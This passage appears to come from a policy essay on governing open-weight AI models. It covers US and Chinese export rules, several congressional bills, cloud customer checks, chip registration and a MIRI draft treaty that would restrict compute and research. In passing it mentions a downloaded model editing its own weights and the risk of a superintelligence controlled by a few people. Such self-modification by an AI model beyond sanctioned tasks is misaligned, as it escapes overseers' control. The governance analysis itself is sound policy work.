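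The same rule formally ended an export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced the control, which covered only certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced it, and it would not have stopped anyone from publishing weights.

The new rule does not directly affect a person with a gaming card, but it could affect which models that person can download. Moonshot calls K3 the world's largest open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The company depends partly on chips rented abroad. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The company expects this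 gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

Suppose each new Moonshot model is two months behind the closed frontier when its weights come out, as K3.1 Pro was. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the lag grows to eight months just before the next release and averages five. If it releases one every year, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Other developers' releases could shorten these lags, but a company with less compute might also be further behind on the day of release.

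Z.ai has had delays too. The Business Times reports that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because American companies had improved their defences against distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model until 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large.

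If that is true, scarce chips may be pushing developers towards models that suit small machines better. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 750 billion parameters takes up 375 GB, so it would fit on a server with eight H200s. K3 is too large for that server at the same precision. A rule that slows the strongest open models could therefore also make good ones easier for individuals to run.

The rule may also make servers cheaper for everyone else. Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. One month's fall is weak evidence, though, and it may have had other causes. At the lower price, the eight B300s needed to run K3 cost about $9,700 a week.

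Chinese companies may find ways around the rule. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found documents showing Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, which US rules ban from China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

China's government could also limit the supply of open models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* describes an exemption for technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

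Under the draft, people could keep using K3.1 Pro, since its weights are already public. Access to future models is less certain, because officials can refuse even a simplified licence. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export. But if China reversed that policy, it could slow the spread of strong open models more than any American law could, because Chinese companies publish most of the best ones.

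In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. This would restrict some companies but not private researchers. The chairs also want the US to build up its own open models, which would give those researchers more models to choose from.

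### Bills before the US Congress

Three proposals would give the federal government new powers over frontier developers. According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would create these powers without setting binding federal safety standards.
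- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement matters most for open weights, because no one can make them private again after release. It could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but a company in China could still publish a similar one. The requirement would also slow releases and give a government office power over what researchers may study. A supporter could answer that only advanced models would need approval and that a mistaken refusal is easier to reverse than a mistaken release.

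Liability would also be a greater burden for open developers, who cannot monitor or withdraw their models after release. It might lead some to test more carefully and others to stop publishing their models. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open models remain three to seven months behind, they would match today's public frontier well before then.

All three proposals focus on the companies that build frontier models. They would affect large clusters and, through them, the supply of models, but they offer no obvious way to find out what someone does with a model already on a private machine.

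The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban based on what a system can do could apply to a model of any size, including one on a home computer. Such a ban avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds but makes it harder for people to know whether their work is legal. Reason magazine argued in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI.

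Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Its effect on individuals would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. A broad definition could cover the experiment in which a downloaded Qwen model edited its own weights for a few hours on one chip. A definition limited to AI that builds a more capable successor would exclude that experiment and most other research on small machines.

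Authorities could rarely detect a violation at home under either definition. Supporters can reply that a law doesn't need to catch every hobbyist to be useful. Large companies would have to obey, most researchers want to keep their jobs and stay within the law, and investors wouldn't fund an illegal project. This is a good answer if the danger comes from large laboratories, but the law would do little to stop a reckless individual.

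### Checking who rents computing power

To reach someone with a single rented server, a government would have to regulate small amounts of computing. It could require cloud companies to verify every customer's identity, much as banks do, and to report or refuse suspicious customers.

Existing rules and proposals have mostly concerned foreign customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. Export conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 require recipients of certain chips in China to screen remote users. The November rule adds checks on ownership. None of these would identify an American who rents eight chips from an American company for a week.

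A universal check would show who rented the server, for how long and perhaps how much data moved in and out, but much less about what the server was used for. An agent that improves a training script looks like an ordinary machine-learning job, and the provider would probably have to read the customer's code to tell them apart. Even then, the provider might not know whether a new optimizer was dangerous.

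Such checks could still help investigators trace an attack run from a rented server. If providers shared their records, they could also detect a customer who split a large training run into many small rentals, because reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,000 server-weeks.

The more useful a check is, the more it intrudes on privacy. Verifying a name is a small burden for most researchers, although it could exclude people without the right documents and those who have reason to fear their government. A shared record of everyone's computing, or routine inspection of their code, would expose unpublished research and commercial secrets. Supporters can reply that providers already know who pays them and could keep the records private unless a customer's use passed some limit. A higher limit would protect more people's privacy but miss more small projects.

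No such scheme covers a gaming card at home or a server in a country that doesn't require checks, although the US could make checks a condition of selling chips to that country.

### Registering chips

A government could instead track the chips themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes this in its chapter on nonproliferation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced AI chips to the material for nuclear weapons and want governments to know where each one is. Security features in the chips could confirm their location or disable them if a smuggler moved them.

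The paper's nonproliferation chapter is mainly about keeping the weights of dangerous models and large amounts of computing from terrorists and other weaker groups. The paper doesn't claim that powerful states can be kept from obtaining frontier AI. Someone who obtained the weights but had few chips could run only a few copies of the model, which would limit a large cyber campaign or a big automated research project, but not misuse that needs little computing.

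Registration would certainly cover the frontier cluster. It would also cover the rented server, because the company that owns the chips would have to register them, but the register wouldn't show what each customer did with them. Whether it covered a gaming card would depend on the cut-off. Under the MIRI draft, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing power, a threshold that a single RTX 5090 does not reach.

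A register would have to include far more than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of that. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image generators, scientific research and other uses.

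That leaves at least 8 million H100-equivalents outside the five, enough in principle for 250 clusters of the size in the table. Their many owners use them for other work, so nobody could simply combine them into a rival laboratory. But a company or government could redirect part of its own supply, and rules that cover only a few named developers would not apply to it. Individuals gain little from this outside compute unless they can afford to rent it. The eight-chip server has about one two-millionth of the world's total compute.

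The share of the world's compute outside the laboratories may shrink. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Controls on a few companies would then cover more of the world's compute, although individuals could still buy gaming cards.

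Chip features that report location or use might also let whoever controls them spy on a customer or shut down another country's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such features are ready. They cite an estimate that developing versions that can resist a capable state would take two to five years, though less secure versions could be ready within months. Until then, they expect inspectors to need physical access.

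### A treaty that also restricts research

The MIRI draft is the most detailed of these attempts to stop the frontier from advancing anywhere. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.

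Because nobody can stop people from using open-weight models they already have, the draft limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP. The rented server would take about a year to use that much, so almost everything individuals now do to improve open models would stay below the limit. Even the unlimited PostTrainBench run, with 4,000 H100-hours, used no more than about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days, and then let inspectors monitor it. Owners could keep using the chips remotely. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025.

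The limit would not cover a gaming card or a privately owned server with eight H200s, but one with eight B300s would slightly exceed it, because each B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100. A rented server normally stands in a data centre with many others, so inspectors would monitor it as part of a larger cluster. The limit would therefore affect where an individual could run K3 privately.

Small clusters would be difficult to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably manageable. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They chose a limit of 16 partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, but they suggest that the coalition might eventually need to reduce it to eight.

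One objection is that the limit is far too strict. By their own calculation, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP even under favourable conditions, and so 200 years to reach 10^26. They answer that nobody knows how much training is dangerous and that better methods will get more capability from the same compute. At the historical rate they use, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A capability that requires 16 H100s today would require about five after one year and less than one after three.

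That arithmetic is also their reason for restricting research. If methods kept improving, ordinary computers could eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is feasible and consider it morally undesirable. To avoid needing it, they would ban or monitor research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI, reduce the compute it needs or make it easier to train outside declared facilities. The restrictions would also cover better AI chips. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars would remain legal.

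This is the only proposal here that deals directly with what an individual might discover. The transformer's original experiments were 250 times smaller than the draft's monitoring threshold, but the research would probably fall under the ban. An agent that tunes a small training script is harder to classify. Most of its improvements matter only to that script, and the few that matter elsewhere, as Muon did, are hard to recognise beforehand, so cautious researchers might avoid the whole area.

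The ban would also restrict freedom the most. The draft prohibits publishing, teaching or funding banned research. Officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics and monitor where they are employed, and some organisations would have American and Chinese auditors on site. A government could use the same powers against critics or competitors.

Scher and colleagues accept that such abuse is possible, but consider the present course more dangerous. They argue that a private company could build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international checks to reduce abuse. They accept the remaining drawbacks because, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who thinks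 the danger is much smaller will find the surveillance much harder to justify.

Countries outside the agreement are another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter or detect others without every country joining. This is plausible for large clusters, which need many specialised chips, but much less plausible for research on hardware that is already widespread. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

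Automated research makes the ban harder to enforce than it looked in 2025. The draft relies partly on inspectors tracking people, because only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to frontier research. A downloaded agent gives some of those skills to anyone who can run it. The agent has no employment for inspectors to monitor, and its owner may never have worked in AI.

Scher and colleagues wrote that as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. They warned that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures. A year later, K3, whose weights were public, closed half the gap to the best human entry in Prime Intellect's study. Inspectors could still make K3 hard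 to run in private, because it needs a large server. They would have much more trouble with smaller models that run on a gaming card. These models are about a year behind the frontier and improve with each release.
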